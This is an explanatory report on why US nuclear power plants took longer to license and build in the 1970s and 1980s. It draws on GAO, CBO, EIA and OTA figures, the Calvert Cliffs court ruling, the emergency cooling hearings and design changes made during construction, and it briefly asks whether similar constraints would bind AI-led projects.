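# Why US nuclear power plants took longer to build in the 1970s and 1980s, and whether such delays would bind AI-led development

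## How a nuclear plant was licensed and built, and how its building time is counted

A nuclear power plant uses a reactor's heat to make steam, which drives a turbine to generate electricity. In the United States, electric utilities order and own these plants, private firms design and build them, and a federal agency decides whether the owner may build and run them. The first of these plants to supply electricity for commercial use, Shippingport in western Pennsylvania, started up in December 1957. Keller (1977), in *Reducing Nuclear Powerplant Leadtimes*, a General Accounting Office (GAO) report to Congress, counted 62 more in operation at the end of 1976 and another 139 under construction or in some phase of licensing.

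Nuclear plants took longer to build as the industry grew. Those started in the mid-1960s took about seven and a half years from site preparation to commercial operation. Those started in the early 1970s took about eleven, and some took far longer. The slowdown began before the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, another Pennsylvania plant, although it is commonly blamed on the regulation that followed. *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (Ehrlich 1979), a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) paper with a preface dated February 1979, reported that the time to plan, site, license and build a reactor had grown from 6 or 7 years to 10 or 11 within a decade. How much of the slowdown the accident explains depends partly on how building time is counted.

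The nuclear record is also relevant to large projects in which AI systems might do much of the design and engineering. Permits, hearings, loans and lawsuits might still limit how fast such projects could go, or the people in charge might find ways around them. Drawing either conclusion from nuclear plants requires knowing which steps a utility had to complete before it could sell power, and which of those steps delayed the others.

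### From plan to power

A project began when a utility forecast enough demand to need a large new plant. The utility then looked for a site and usually hired an architect-engineer, the firm that designs the plant around the reactor and often manages its construction. Leading firms included Bechtel, Sargent & Lundy and Stone & Webster. Babcock & Wilcox, Combustion Engineering, General Electric or Westinghouse supplied the reactor. The architect-engineer, the utility or a third firm handled the rest, including the control systems and the containment (the heavy concrete shield around the reactor). Because no single contractor designed a whole plant, the regulator still had to check that the standard parts fitted the non-standard parts and the site. Keller found this to be a major reason why standard designs had not yet shortened reviews.

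Planning took about two years, during which the utility also gathered a year of environmental data and wrote the documents the regulator would examine. These were mainly an environmental report and a preliminary safety analysis report, which described the design and how it met the rules.

The utility then applied for a construction permit, the federal license to start building. Applications went to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) until January 1975 and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) after that. Ehrlich describes the procedure as it stood in the late 1970s. NRC staff first checked whether the application was complete enough to accept, which meant having 80 percent of the required information. They then sent the utility two rounds of questions, generally several hundred in all, and wrote a safety evaluation. The evaluation went to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards,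 an independent board of 15 nuclear experts, which held public meetings and gave its view of the plant's safety in a letter. Alongside the safety review, the staff prepared an environmental statement, the Environmental Protection Agency looked at discharges into water, and the Attorney General considered whether the project broke antitrust law. The NRC also asked whether the utility needed the power and could pay for the plant.

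Next came a public hearing, which the law required for every construction permit. An Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, made up of a lawyer and two technically qualified members, heard the case. Members of the public, organizations or governments could join as parties, called intervenors. The board could grant or refuse the permit, and its decision could be appealed within the NRC and then in the courts. For applications that the regulator accepted between 1971 and 1975, Keller gives an average time from acceptance to permit of 24 months for the 17 with uncontested hearings and 29 months for the 24 with contested ones. The five-month difference is not a reliable measure of the delay caused by opposition, since people were probably more likely to contest plants with harder sites and designs.

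States had their own powers over every aspect of a plant except radiation. Since 1970, 23 of them had passed laws requiring some form of state review before construction, and these reviews did not always fit the federal timetable. New York's review took two years or more and did not start until a utility had applied to build a particular plant on a particular site.

Once the utility had a construction permit, it could build the reactor. According to Ehrlich, engineers had finished only 30 to 35 percent of a reactor's design when the NRC reviewed it for the permit, and they completed the rest, with NRC approval, during construction. About a third of the way through construction, when the basic housing was usually up, crews set the pressure vessel (the steel vessel that holds the fuel) into its mounts. They then built the piping, controls and containment around it. Keller put the construction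 stage at about six years.

Two or more years before construction ended, the utility submitted a final safety analysis report and applied for an operating license, the second federal license, which it needed before it could load fuel. The review resembled the earlier one, except that the board held a hearing only if an interested party asked for it. Once it had the license, the utility loaded the fuel, started the first sustained chain reaction, and tested the plant for about six months. The plant then began commercial operation, and from that date it counted as a regular source of power.

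The NRC timed the operating license review to run alongside construction, so it added nothing to the total time of a project that went to plan. The permit review did add time, because little could happen on the site until it ended. In December 1976, the NRC's executive director for operations wrote in reply to the GAO that licensing was on the critical path, the chain of steps that sets the finishing date, for no more than about three of the ten years. He was defending his agency, but his figure agrees with the GAO's own durations. It leaves out some of the regulator's influence, though, because two-thirds of the design was still open when building started, and a new safety rule could lead to a design change long after the permit was issued. Keller lists new rules among the ordinary reasons for such changes, along with better engineering solutions and attempts to save money.

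Some work also began before the construction permit was issued. From April 1974 the regulator issued limited work authorizations, which let a utility prepare the site once the environmental part of the review was complete. Before the mid-1970s it had already allowed substantial early work, in some cases a fifth of the project's total labor.

### The clocks

The steps overlap, so writers who say how long a plant "took" may be measuring quite different intervals. The following are in common use.

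| From | To | What the interval takes in |
|---|---|---|
| Application for a construction permit | Construction permit | Permit review time; no planning and no work after the permit |
| Construction permit | Fuel loading | Most of the building, but not the early site work or the final tests |
| Application for a construction permit | Fuel loading | Review and building together, without planning or the final tests |
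| Site preparation | Commercial operation | All the physical work and the final tests; little of the permit review |
| Utility's announcement | Commercial operation | Nearly everything, including years when the project was only an intention |
| First concrete | First power to the grid | The core of the building work; usual in international comparisons |

For the 16 reactors whose applications the AEC accepted in 1973 and whose owners did not later postpone them, construction started an average of 17.5 months after acceptance, but permits came after an average of 28.5 months, according to the table in Ehrlich. Counting building time from the permit therefore misses an average of 11 months of work at these sites.

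According to the NRC, Clinton 1 in Illinois received its construction permit on February 24, 1976, received its operating license on April 17, 1987, and entered commercial operation on November 24, 1987. Its building time is therefore 134 months if counted to the license and 141 if counted to commercial operation. Nine Mile Point 1 in New York received its permit in April 1965 and entered commercial operation on December 1, 1969, according to Patel's table in *The Big Picture*, which draws on NRC data. That is about 56 months from permit to commercial operation, compared with Clinton's 141.

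Ehrlich's paper measures building time in several ways. Total lead time, which covers planning, permit review and construction, rose from 6 or 7 years to 10 or 11. Construction alone, from permit to reactor start-up, rose from about five years for reactors completed in the early 1970s to a projected seven and a half or so for plants that utilities then expected to complete over the next several years. That projection proved too low. Adding eleven months for early site work and six for testing gives about 107 months from site preparation to commercial operation, but the plants took about 132.

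### Planned and realized time

The figure of 132 months comes from *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*, a 1986 report by the Energy Information Administration, the Department of Energy's statistical agency. The agency counted from the start of construction reported by the utility, which was almost always the start of site preparation, to commercial operation. It calls this interval "lead-time", but this report calls it construction time because it excludes planning. Utilities had filed regular progress reports since the mid-1960s, so the agency could also find how long each owner expected construction to take when work began. The last column below shows slippage, the number of months by which the average plant overran its owner's original schedule.

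| Work began | Plants | Owner's plan at the start (months) | Realized (months) | Slippage (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | 52 | 91 | 39 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | 55 | 107 | 52 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | 59 | 132 | 73 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | 65 | 131 | 66 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | 68 | 132 | 64 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | 74 | 112 | 38 |

Realized building time rose by 41 months between plants started in 1966–67 and those started in 1974–75. Owners' planned time rose by 16 months, from 52 to 68, and slippage beyond the plan rose by 25, from 39 to 64. Utilities therefore allowed for about two-fifths of the increase before breaking ground, perhaps because of larger reactors, stricter rules they already knew about, or experience with earlier jobs, but did not anticipate the other three-fifths.

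The split between longer plans and slippage changed over time. Realized time had already risen by the full 41 months with the plants of 1970–71, but only 7 of those months came from longer plans, and the other 34 were added slippage. After that, realized time stayed flat while plans kept lengthening, so schedules came to include some of what had earlier been overrun. Even the earliest group took 91 months against a planned 52, so schedules were already optimistic before the slowdown.

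Owners continued to underestimate building times after construction began. Those who started in 1970–71 expected construction to take 59 months at the outset, 77 when the plant was a quarter complete, 92 at the halfway point and 110 when it was 90 percent complete. Even that last estimate was 22 months too low. Design changes, falling demand and scarce money all contributed, but the table does not show how much each added to the delay.

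### The cut-off

Most of the drop in construction time in the last row, to 112 months for plants begun in 1976–77, may be an effect of the sample. The Energy Information Administration included only plants that their owners expected to be in commercial operation by the end of 1986. A plant begun in January 1976 could therefore have taken at most 132 months, and one begun in December 1977 about 109. The sample left out any slower plants begun in those years and included only five. The limit also affects the 1974–75 group. A plant begun at the end of 1975 could have taken at most 132 months, which is the average the agency reports for the group, so the true average for all plants begun in those years was very likely higher.

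A further bias in the same direction comes from eight plants in the last two groups that were unfinished. For these the agency used the owners' estimates, although such estimates were too short even for nearly complete plants, according to its own table. Clinton 1, one of the eight, is in the sample as a plant due by the end of 1986, but it reached commercial operation almost eleven months after that. The agency acknowledged that these plants might not be representative. It reran its statistical analysis of construction time without the units whose completion dates were uncertain, and says that its most significant results held. But those are the units one would expect to be slowest.

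The building-time figures leave out canceled plants because they have no completion date, so the years their owners spent on them are not counted. The NRC lists Forked River 1 in New Jersey, canceled in 1980, and Grand Gulf 2 in Mississippi, canceled in 1990, as projects that already held construction permits. The figures also leave out early "turnkey" plants, which vendors sold at a fixed price, because their reported costs did not reflect what they cost to build. If those plants were built faster than the rest, 91 months is too high a starting point.

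Ehrlich's table, which groups reactors by the year of their permit, shows the same weakness more clearly. The average time from application to fuel loading was 82 months for 1968 permits and 55 months for 1969 permits. The 1969 average omits two of that year's seven reactors, which were unfinished when the count was made in October 1977, so the drop overstates the improvement.

Grouping reactors by the year they were finished avoids losing the slow plants, but it mixes plants started under very different rules. A plant that took seventeen years from 1968 and one that took ten years from 1975 would both appear under 1985. In an industry's early years, only plants built quickly can have been finished, so a chart by completion date starts low and keeps climbing long after a chart by starting date has leveled off. When plants are grouped by starting date, the whole increase occurs among those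 begun by 1971. A chart by completion date tends to show the steepest rise in the 1980s, which makes it natural to blame Three Mile Island.

The accident could still have delayed plants begun years before it. A plant begun in 1970 or 1971 that took 132 months was finished in 1981 or 1982, so its last years of building came after March 1979. The plants begun in 1968–69 are better evidence that building times were growing before the accident. The average plant in that group took 107 months, 16 more than in the previous group, and was finished around the end of 1977. A few of the 26, including Diablo Canyon 1 in California, were still waiting to operate in 1979.

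Writers often say that building times doubled, which is about right for the time from application to permit. Ehrlich reports that this step usually took one to two years in the 1960s and about three in the 1970s. Some pairs of plants also differ by that much or more. Clinton 1, for example, took two and a half times as long as Nine Mile Point 1 from permit to commercial operation. Other measures grew less. Total lead time rose by about 60 percent between the midpoints of Ehrlich's ranges, and the time from permit to start-up rose by half. The time from site preparation to commercial operation rose by 45 percent, though the cut-off means that the real increase was somewhat higher. For that time to have doubled, the average plant of 1974–75 would have needed 182 months, or more than fifteen years.

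## 1956 to 1974: quick early builds, larger reactors and slower construction permits

In the mid-1960s, utilities had some reason to expect quick construction. The AEC issued only 23 construction permits for power reactors between 1956 and the end of 1966, according to a table in Ehrlich, and it usually took about a year or less to review an application. The reactors were small. The seven that received permits in 1960 averaged 45 megawatts, less than a twentieth of the size that became normal in the 1970s.

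General Electric and Westinghouse also sold some plants on a "turnkey" basis, at a fixed price, and covered any overruns themselves. Both firms lost substantial sums on these contracts, partly because they underestimated construction costs and partly because they did not foresee competitors entering the market. They accepted some risk on purpose, to promote reactors and learn to build them more efficiently. Outsiders heard little about the overruns. The AEC's annual reports on the industry mentioned no construction delays or cost overruns until the volume for 1969, according to *New Reports?* (Davis 2018), an article for the American Nuclear Society based on those reports. A utility comparing a reactor with a coal plant therefore saw the reactor's fixed price but not what it had cost to build.

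Oyster Creek in New Jersey, ordered in 1963, was the first nuclear plant that a utility bought purely because it expected it to be cheaper than a fossil-fuel plant. Utilities ordered no commercial reactors in 1964, seven in 1965, 20 in 1966 and more than 30 in 1967. Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, a history of the AEC's regulation of nuclear power, calls this the "great bandwagon market". Owners of the 20 reactors ordered in 1966 expected six to enter service in 1970, nine in 1971, four in 1972 and one in 1973. Three-quarters were due within about five years of the order, which was just enough time for a ten-month permit review and the 52 months that owners then allowed for construction. Plants begun in 1966 and 1967 took 91 months for construction alone.

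The AEC first admitted to serious delays in its report for 1969. Early in 1968, most utility executives had expected the 13 plants due in 1969 and 1970 to be on time. By the end of 1969, 11 of the 13 were running 2 to 13 months behind their original schedules. The AEC listed regulation and late reactor vessels among the reasons, but put most of the blame on firms that had never built a nuclear plant and could not find experienced workers. The AEC was itself the regulator, so it had an interest in where the blame fell. Vessels were in fact scarce. At first only two American companies, Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering, could make the largest ones in a factory. Chicago Bridge & Iron then began to build vessels at the plant sites, and Japanese and European firms took some of the remaining orders.

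Owners who broke ground in 1970 and 1971 overran their planned construction times by more than earlier owners had, although the AEC thought in its report for 1970 that the worst delays were over. According to *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 2* (Davis 2018), contractors had made up some of the time lost to late vessels, and the agency suggested that the industry might now be overestimating how long construction would take.

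### Larger reactors

Reactors completed in 1970 averaged 604 megawatts, and those completed in 1976 averaged 901. Utilities expected the reactors due in 1983 to average 1,105. Average size rose even faster at the permit stage, from 50 megawatts for the one reactor permitted in 1963 to 552 for the three permitted in 1964. Ehrlich puts the country's entire nuclear capacity in 1967 at about 1,000 megawatts, which is less than the average size of a reactor permitted in 1973. Nobody had operated a plant of that size, so the AEC's reviewers had to judge most of the new designs from calculations.

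Size mattered for safety because the radioactive material in a reactor's fuel keeps decaying and producing heat after the reactor shuts down. In the first moments, this heat is 6 or 7 percent of the reactor's full heat output. For a plant that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity, and so about 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is roughly 200 megawatts. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel will melt unless something else removes this heat. Regulators had generally assumed that the containment would hold whatever came out of a melted core, but in 1967 an AEC task force on core melting concluded that it could fail under some severe conditions. Safety then depended much more on preventing a meltdown with the emergency core cooling system, a set of pumps and tanks that floods the core when normal cooling is lost. Engineers had little experimental evidence on how well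 this system would work.

In a 1974 document on standardized plants, the AEC attributed the steady growth in review times to increasing plant size. Each new plant tended to be larger than the last one ordered, so reviewers had to examine it in more depth to maintain the same level of safety. The agency added that utilities had little reason to order standard designs while sizes kept rising. It eventually froze the size of new reactors.

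### What utilities blamed

Starting in 1967, the Federal Power Commission (FPC), which regulated interstate sales of electricity, asked utilities why their new plants were late. Messing (1978) collected the results in *Reasons for Delay in Powerplant Licensing and Construction*, written for the Environmental Policy Institute, an environmental group. The first analysis, from 1972, covered 129 nuclear and fossil-fuel plants of more than 300 megawatts that entered service between 1967 and 1971. Each year, 58 to 85 percent of the large new units were late. The table below totals the main causes utilities gave, and its last column shows the FPC's separate figures for nuclear plants due in 1973.

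| Cause given by the utility | 1967–71, all large plants (times cited) | 1973–74, large coal and nuclear plants (times cited) | 1973, nuclear plants only (months of delay, summed over plants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction strikes | 40 | 9 | 18 |
| Shortage of labor | 22 | 13 | 18 |
| Poor labor productivity | 14 | 21 | 84 |
| Late delivery of equipment | 21 | 19 | 68 |
| Equipment failures | 27 | 6 | 15 |
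| Regulatory changes and permit problems | 8 | 32 | 23 |
| Legal challenges | none listed | 12 | 9 |

From 1967 to 1971, the most cited causes of delay were strikes, equipment failures, labor shortages and late deliveries, and regulation was a minor complaint. In 1973 and 1974, utilities cited rule changes, permit problems and lawsuits 44 times, about as often as strikes, shortages and poor productivity together (43). Messing concluded that regulation had not been a major cause of delay over the decade to 1976, with 51 citations against 154 for suppliers and 142 for labor. But his totals don't show the change after 1971, and he counted legal challenges as miscellaneous rather than regulatory.

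Counts like these are weak evidence, as Messing himself says. Utilities filled in the questionnaires, and nobody checked their answers. Managers could more easily report that workers were unproductive than that they themselves were. A utility could also name several causes for one plant, and each counted once whether it had delayed the plant by a week or a year. Most of the counts mix nuclear plants with coal plants, which were delayed much less. In 1971, for example, the three nuclear plants that came into service accounted for 48,000 megawatt-months of capacity lost to delay, compared with 36,000 for all 27 fossil-fuel units.

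The figures for nuclear plants due in 1973 are better because they measure months. Regulatory changes and legal challenges accounted for 32 of the 261 plant-months of delay that utilities reported, or about 12 percent. William Doub, an AEC commissioner, said in 1973 that even doubling or tripling the regulatory share would do little to close the gap with construction and manufacturing problems. But a plant due that year would ordinarily have received its construction permit in about 1967 or 1968, when reviews were still short. The survey did not cover the slower permits of the early 1970s, because the plants waiting for them were years from completion.

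### Slower permits

Ehrlich's table groups permits by the year in which the regulator issued them and counts from the utility's application to the permit.

| Year of permit | Reactors | Average size (megawatts) | Average permit review time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 14 | 764 | 10 |
| 1968 | 23 | 814 | 14 |
| 1969 | 7 | 910 | 18 |
| 1970 | 14 | 764 | 20 |
| 1971 | 4 | 963 | 21 |
| 1972 | 14 | 815 | 35 |
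| 1973 | 14 | 1,076 | 34 |
| 1974 | 9 | 1,069 | 31 |
| 1975 | 9 | 1,166 | 26 |
| 1976 | 9 | 1,136 | 25 |
| 1977 | 11 | 1,120 | 39 |

Most of a permit review took place before site work began, so the rise in building times added to the delay from these slower permits.

Reviews took twice as long for 1970 permits as for 1967 permits, although the average reactor was the same size. Reviews for 1972 permits took even longer, although those reactors were smaller than the ones permitted in 1969. Size alone does not explain the longer reviews, though questions raised by large reactors could have slowed the review of every later plant. Later studies tried to separate the effects of reactor size and regulation on construction time.

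The AEC also had a backlog of reactors to license. In its report for 1971, it attributed its growing licensing burden to the orders of 1965 to 1968, new environmental laws, and more and longer public hearings (Davis 2018, *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 3*). The reactors in the backlog also differed from one another because four competing vendors were still changing their designs, so the agency could reuse less of its earlier work than it could have with a few standard plants.

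### Calvert Cliffs

The steepest increase, from 21 months to 35, followed a court ruling about Baltimore Gas and Electric's Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect on January 1, 1970, required every federal agency to write a detailed statement of the environmental effects of any major action and the alternatives to it, and to weigh those effects in its decision. Until then the AEC had maintained that it had authority only over radiation. But nuclear plants also release large amounts of warm water into rivers and bays, and opponents had begun to object to its effect on fish and other wildlife.

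The AEC published its rules for applying the new law in December 1970. A local group, the Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, challenged four parts of the rules, but did not object to the environmental statements, which the AEC's staff would write. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the group on July 23, 1971. Representative John Dingell had the opinion reprinted in the Congressional Record's *Extensions of Remarks* (1971).

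| AEC rule | What the court required |
|---|---|
| A licensing board considered environmental effects only if someone in the case raised them. | The board had to consider them in every case and make its own check of the staff's work. |
| Nobody could raise environmental effects other than radiation at a hearing announced before March 4, 1971. | The law had applied since January 1970, and the AEC could not put off compliance for 14 months. |
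| If another agency certified that a plant met its standards, for example on water quality, the AEC treated the question as settled. | The certificate was only a minimum. The AEC still had to weigh the remaining damage against the plant's benefits. |
| If a plant already had a construction permit from before the law, the AEC would not consider environmental changes until the operating license. | The AEC should seriously consider a temporary halt in construction while it reviewed the plant. |

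Judge Skelly Wright wrote that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation of NEPA makes a mockery of the Act." The court thought that judges could rarely overturn an agency's final balance of costs and benefits, but had to reverse a decision if the agency had not done the balancing fully and in good faith. It did not say that any plant was too harmful to build, but it said that delay and expense did not excuse an agency from the procedure. The AEC had defended its March 1971 cut-off as a way to avoid holding up plants that the country urgently needed. Its loss in court probably delayed them for longer than starting full reviews in early 1970 would have.

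The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did not appeal. It changed its rules to require its own review of environmental effects that other agencies already regulated. By its estimate, the new rules directly affected 66 applications covering 97 reactors, along with five operating licenses issued since January 1970 and ten provisional ones. The effect on plants under construction was smaller than the court's language might suggest. *Resources*, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, reported at the time that the AEC had partly suspended work in only a few cases, mostly because of transmission lines. The AEC let construction at Calvert Cliffs continue because it judged that further building would do little environmental harm and that stopping would be very expensive. In April 1972 the same appeals court rejected as premature a request to halt work at a plant during its environmental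 review, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's digest of *Coalition for Safe Nuclear Power v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1972).

Reviews of new permit applications took longer after the July 1971 court ruling. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, a statistical study of nuclear licensing, quotes a 1978 book by Bupp and Derian in which licensing "came to a standstill for 18 months". That may be somewhat too strong, since Ehrlich's table lists 14 permits for 1972. Benson found that reviews averaged 14 months for permits issued before the ruling, 40 months for applications pending at the time, and 33 months for applications made afterward. The 40-month average overstates the ruling's effect, because reviews that were already slow for other reasons were more likely to still be open when the court ruled. Benson also notes that reviews were lengthening in the late 1960s, so the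 ruling cannot account for the whole trend.

Ehrlich's figures by year of application help separate the ruling's effect from other causes. The 18 reactors whose applications the AEC accepted in 1970 waited an average of 37.5 months for a permit. Excluding reactors whose owners postponed them, the average was 24.5 months for the eight accepted in 1971 and 16 months for the four accepted in 1972. Once the new rules were in place, the AEC could issue a permit quite quickly. The average rose to 28.5 months for 1973 applications. By then environmental reviews took about 12 months, half as long as for the 1970 applications, but safety reviews took 23. The AEC also had far more work, as it accepted 32 applications in 1973 and 40 in 1974, compared with six in 1972.

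Davis reports a much larger effect. Using material from the AEC and architect-engineers, he says the ruling immediately added two years to a project that would otherwise have taken six. That may be right for utilities that had to collect environmental data before they could apply, a step the review times don't include. But the environmental review itself ran alongside the safety review, and after 1972 it was the shorter of the two.

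### Emergency cooling and the hearings

Safety reviews were slow partly because the AEC was still arguing about emergency core cooling. According to an NRC history, work on the Loss of Fluid Test (LOFT) reactor in Idaho had raised doubts about whether emergency cooling systems could cope with a major loss of cooling water. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the AEC, publicized similar doubts. In January 1972 the AEC opened a hearing to write a general rule on emergency cooling, so that licensing boards would not have to settle the question plant by plant.

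The hearing lasted until July 1973. Benson's list of participants includes AEC staff, three states, several utilities, all four reactor manufacturers and an alliance of sixty private groups. The participants produced more than 20,000 pages of testimony and 30,000 pages of supporting documents. Critics accused the AEC of hiding its own engineers' doubts and intimidating those who disagreed. The AEC issued the new requirements in December 1973 and applied them to reactors that already had licenses, which it rarely did with major rules.

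Questions about individual plants continued after the general rule. Ehrlich studied 24 projects that received construction permits in the mid-1970s and found that the permits took an average of ten months longer than the regulator's 21-month target. Questions about the basic reactor design, usually the reliability of the emergency cooling system, delayed eight projects. Geology and earthquakes delayed seven, and public participation delayed six. Several causes often affected the same plant, so these counts do not measure each cause's share of the ten months. Ehrlich estimated that technical safety and environmental questions added about six months on average and that public participation added about as much, with some overlap between the two.

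Benson cites a 1973 estimate by Green that opponents usually intervened in licensing cases from about 1968. They raised concerns about safety, radiation and the warm water that plants discharged, and some used the hearings to challenge national energy policy. Hearing officers hesitated to stop them because a court might overturn the licensing decision. The Supreme Court did not limit judges' power to add to an agency's procedures until 1978, in a case over the Vermont Yankee plant.

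Intervenors' objections in construction permit hearings usually failed. In a 1979 study that Benson summarizes, Cohen found that hearing officers rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections and accepted only four that she counted as major. But hearings with certain objections took longer than others in the same year. Objections about preventing or containing accidents were associated with an extra 11.2 months, those about quality assurance, evacuation or plant security with 7.1, and those about the environmental statement with 6.4, though the last figure is less certain. Purely procedural objections made no measurable difference. Cohen concluded that most of the delay came from the regulator's own uncertainty about safety, and that opponents had little success in stalling for its own sake. This seems the best reading of her results, although plants that already worried the staff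 probably also drew more objections.

Commissioner Doub made a similar case to Congress in 1974. He accepted that licensing had been on the critical path for a significant number of reactors in recent years, but denied that the delays were unreasonable where reviews had raised safety or environmental issues that took time to resolve. He attributed the delays to the early state of the technology, and the backlog of 1970 and 1971 to new environmental concerns, more public intervention, a rush of orders, and the technical problems of larger, more complex plants.

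Doub's defense covers only part of the backlog. Some plants waited because the AEC had too many applications, and others went back for environmental review because a court had thrown out the AEC's rules. Neither group was waiting for anyone to solve a safety problem. His argument is strongest for the emergency cooling dispute, where the regulator did not know whether an essential system would work.

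### From the AEC to the NRC

The hearings damaged the AEC's reputation, which was already suffering because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 had given it the conflicting jobs of promoting and regulating nuclear power. James Schlesinger, an economist who became chairman in August 1971, told the industry that October not to expect the agency to fight the industry's political and commercial battles. He and another new commissioner were largely responsible for the decision not to appeal the Calvert Cliffs ruling. Congress separated the two jobs in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which Walker and Wellock treat as the origin of the NRC in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2024* (2024). The Energy Research and Development Administration took over the AEC's reactor research.

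Review times had started to fall before the change. According to Davis (2019), *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, the AEC claimed in its last annual report, published in late 1974, to have cut the time from application to permit to 19 months. Ehrlich's average for permits issued that year is 31 months. NRC witnesses told Congress in June 1975 that the combined safety and environmental reviews had fallen to 19 months, from 31 for applications accepted in fiscal year 1970, so the AEC may have been counting only the staff's work. The AEC also issued 13 operating licenses in ten months of 1974, which suggests it had cleared much of its backlog of finished plants.

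Permits issued in 1976 took an average of 25 months, ten fewer than in 1972 but two and a half times as long as in 1967. The average rose to 39 months in 1977. The regulator was probably not responsible for all of that increase. By then, many utilities had postponed their own projects because demand was falling and money was short. Owners had postponed 27 of the 40 reactors whose applications the AEC accepted in 1974, 15 to a later date and 12 indefinitely. The 13 that stayed on schedule waited an average of about 27 months for a permit, compared with an actual or expected 44 months for the 15 with new dates.

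## 1974 to 1979: design changes during construction, falling demand and scarce money

Between 1974 and 1979, many plants that already had construction permits fell years behind schedule. Engineers were still changing the designs during construction, so crews had to redo some of the work. Owners also deliberately slowed projects because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than forecast and they could not raise enough money. The Congressional Budget Office tried to measure these causes in 1978 and 1979 and concluded that slow demand growth and a shortage of money had caused more delay than regulation. Its count is the most detailed from the period, but it probably understates the delay caused by regulation and by problems on the building sites.

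### How a design change lengthens a build

Utilities left about two-thirds of a plant's design until after the construction permit. They feared that if they submitted more of the design early, the NRC would use the extra time to ask for more changes, according to *Statement of Alice M. Rivlin* (1978), the CBO director's testimony to a House subcommittee. Because design continued during construction, a new rule could affect drawings, parts on order and finished work all at once.

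Pipe supports are a good example. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technology, described how they changed in *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of its 1984 report on nuclear power. Early plants used simple cast or machined supports that cost several hundred dollars each. In the late 1970s, new requirements for restraining pipes during earthquakes led builders to replace these with "snubbers", which cost many thousands. A snubber is a kind of shock absorber that lets a pipe expand slowly as it heats but stops it from moving suddenly. Other supports became more massive and had to fit the pipes much more closely. When a rule like this reached a half-built plant, the work went roughly as follows:

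1. Engineers recalculated the forces on the whole run of pipe, because changing one support alters the load on its neighbors.
2. They redesigned the supports and checked whether the walls and floors could carry the heavier load. Where the concrete had already set, they had to find a way to anchor new steel in it.
3. Buyers changed their orders, and suppliers had to deliver the new parts with the inspection records that nuclear work required.
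4. Crews cut out the old supports and put in the new ones. A bulkier support could take up space meant for electrical cables, so the electricians' drawings changed too.
5. Inspectors checked the new welds, and engineers corrected the records that the NRC would examine before it issued the operating license.
6. Crews without drawings, parts or an inspector's approval waited, or moved to another area and got in the way of the people working there.

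In an invented example, a plant needs 400 supports and a crew installs ten a week, so the job should take 40 weeks. After 30 weeks, a new rule requires a different design for the 100 supports not yet installed and for 100 of the 300 already in place. The crew waits 12 weeks for new drawings and parts. Replacing a support takes twice as long as installing one, because the crew has to remove the old one first, so the 100 replacements take 20 weeks and the last 100 supports take 10. The job takes 72 weeks instead of 40. If the rule had come before the crew started, the engineers would have had to redo some drawings, but the crew would have lost no time.

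A good manager could recover some of the 12 idle weeks by giving the crew other work, and the whole plant would be late only if the piping was on the critical path. Some rework came from design errors rather than rules. Engineers worked from two-dimensional drawings and could easily give a pipe and a cable the same space without noticing until a crew tried to install the second one.

Cables went through a similar change after a March 1975 fire at Browns Ferry, a Tennessee Valley Authority plant in Alabama. The fire burned cables, including some that served the emergency cooling systems. Plants have duplicate safety systems in case one fails, but a single fire can disable both if their cables run close together. The NRC responded with more detailed fire protection standards. For a plant under construction, separating cables meant new routes, longer runs and more supports in rooms already partly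 filled with other equipment. Ehrlich put the cost of the new fire rules at about $1 million per reactor, less than a tenth of one percent of the $1.2 billion that a large reactor then cost, but he gives no figure for the time they took.

Between December 1972 and early 1977, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards identified 72 safety issues that applied to all or many plants, and the regulator settled 41 of them through new regulations or other requirements. To control the flow of new requirements, the NRC put all those its reviewers used into one document, the Standard Review Plan. Any change to the plan needed approval from the head of reactor regulation, who had to compare its safety value with its effect on costs and schedules. Keller found that this had only partly worked, because NRC staff had imposed new requirements on some projects without management's approval. Such requirements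 could force a utility to redesign parts, stop work or make expensive modifications. Keller did not say how often this happened, and his team visited only three utilities and one utility service company.

The NRC defended the changes in its safety requirements by saying that they almost always came from experience with operating plants. It expected that experience to grow as more plants started up, and to remain the main reason for new requirements. This is a fair reason for the rules, but utilities had ordered dozens of large plants before anyone had much experience of running one, and were building them while the NRC was still learning from the plants in operation.

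### More material and much more labor

The OTA collected figures on how much cable and labor a plant required.

| Item | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical cable (feet per megawatt) | About 2,000, for a typical plant to be built in 1971 | About 5,000, the average of eight plants due in 1982–85 |
| Craft labor (work-hours per kilowatt) | 3.5, for a plant started in 1967 | 21.6, the average of 16 plants due in 1982–85 |
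| Non-manual field and engineering work (work-hours per kilowatt) | 1.3, in 1967 | 9.2, in 1980 |

Craft labor is work by manual trades such as pipefitters, electricians and carpenters. The OTA attributed the increases to more complex plants and to the rework needed to meet stricter quality control. The later figures include work done after the Three Mile Island accident, so they overstate how much had changed by 1979.

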